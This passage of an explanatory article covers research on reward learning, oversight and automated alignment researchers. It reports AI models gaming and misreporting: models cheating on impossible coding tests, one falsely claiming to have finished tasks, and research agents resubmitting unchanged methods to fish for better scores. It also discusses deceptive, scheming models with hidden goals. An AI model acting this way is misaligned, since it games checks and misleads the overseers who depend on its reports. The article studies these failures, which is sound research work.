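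Researchers still disagree about how likely deceptive behaviour is. Christiano thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but are far too weak to justify 90% confidence that it would emerge despite simple countermeasures.

If the worry is right, neither better oversight nor better reward models would be enough, whichever came first. Developers would also have to study how policies generalize, examine their internal workings and test them under conditions unlike training. Accurate rewards would still help, because they work against any goal that leads to bad behaviour during training. A better evaluator is also better at spotting bad behaviour in tests. Bowkis and colleagues reach their pessimistic conclusions while assuming that no system is scheming, so solving the problem of hidden goals would not remove the need for good evaluation.

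### What automated researchers change

Developers have continued to train capable models while these questions remain open. Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other kinds of work, an idea for which they cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They argue that models' good writing is little evidence about tasks where human judgement fails, because people can judge writing fairly reliably, so the skill may have come from direct feedback. They also cite developers' reports on tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

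Developers also plan to have AI systems do more of the alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to raise the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. Each copy could run experiments, share findings with the others and send its ideas to a server for a score.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could not copy answers from a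 stronger model.

Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five public benchmarks, of the share of possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 90% on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, whereas an ordinary average would be 63%, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score well. The team rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

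The best methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%.

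The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result, whereas the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding training hardware, while one person costs $1,200 for eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

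Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best training data brought the Opus model to 65% on a simulated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The same audit had guided the search, so the 65% may be too high.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems because existing benchmarks could score the work, and they name scalable oversight as an example of research that is hard to supervise. Their results therefore suggest that automation will speed up the measurable parts of reward learning before the hardest parts of oversight.

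Even a measurable target needs protection from cheating. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The performance gap recovered would be especially vulnerable to such resubmissions when the teacher's performance is close to the ceiling.

More research also doesn't guarantee a more reliable conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues warn that studies by similar agents may share the same mistakes, especially if the agents were trained against the same reward model. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about 6 times in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the flaw whenever the assumption is false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%.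 Someone has to notice the shared assumption, and more studies of the same kind won't help with that.

The best order for this research depends partly on which work automation speeds up most. Suppose the remaining work on reward learning and the work on oversight would each take people 24 months, and automation makes only the reward-learning work ten times faster. Doing one after the other would then take about 26 months instead of 48. Doing both at once would take 24 months with or without automation, because oversight would be no faster. If automation develops this way, people should start on the hardest oversight problems now and leave more of the measurable work on reward learning to automated researchers.

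The division is less strict in practice. Agents could help with some oversight research too, because sandwiching experiments have answer keys, but confirming a reward model on questions that nobody can answer would still be slow. Chen and colleagues also expect their own kind of work to slow down, because some failures may appear only after a system has worked on a task for days, and an agent can't test hundreds of ideas when each test takes that long.
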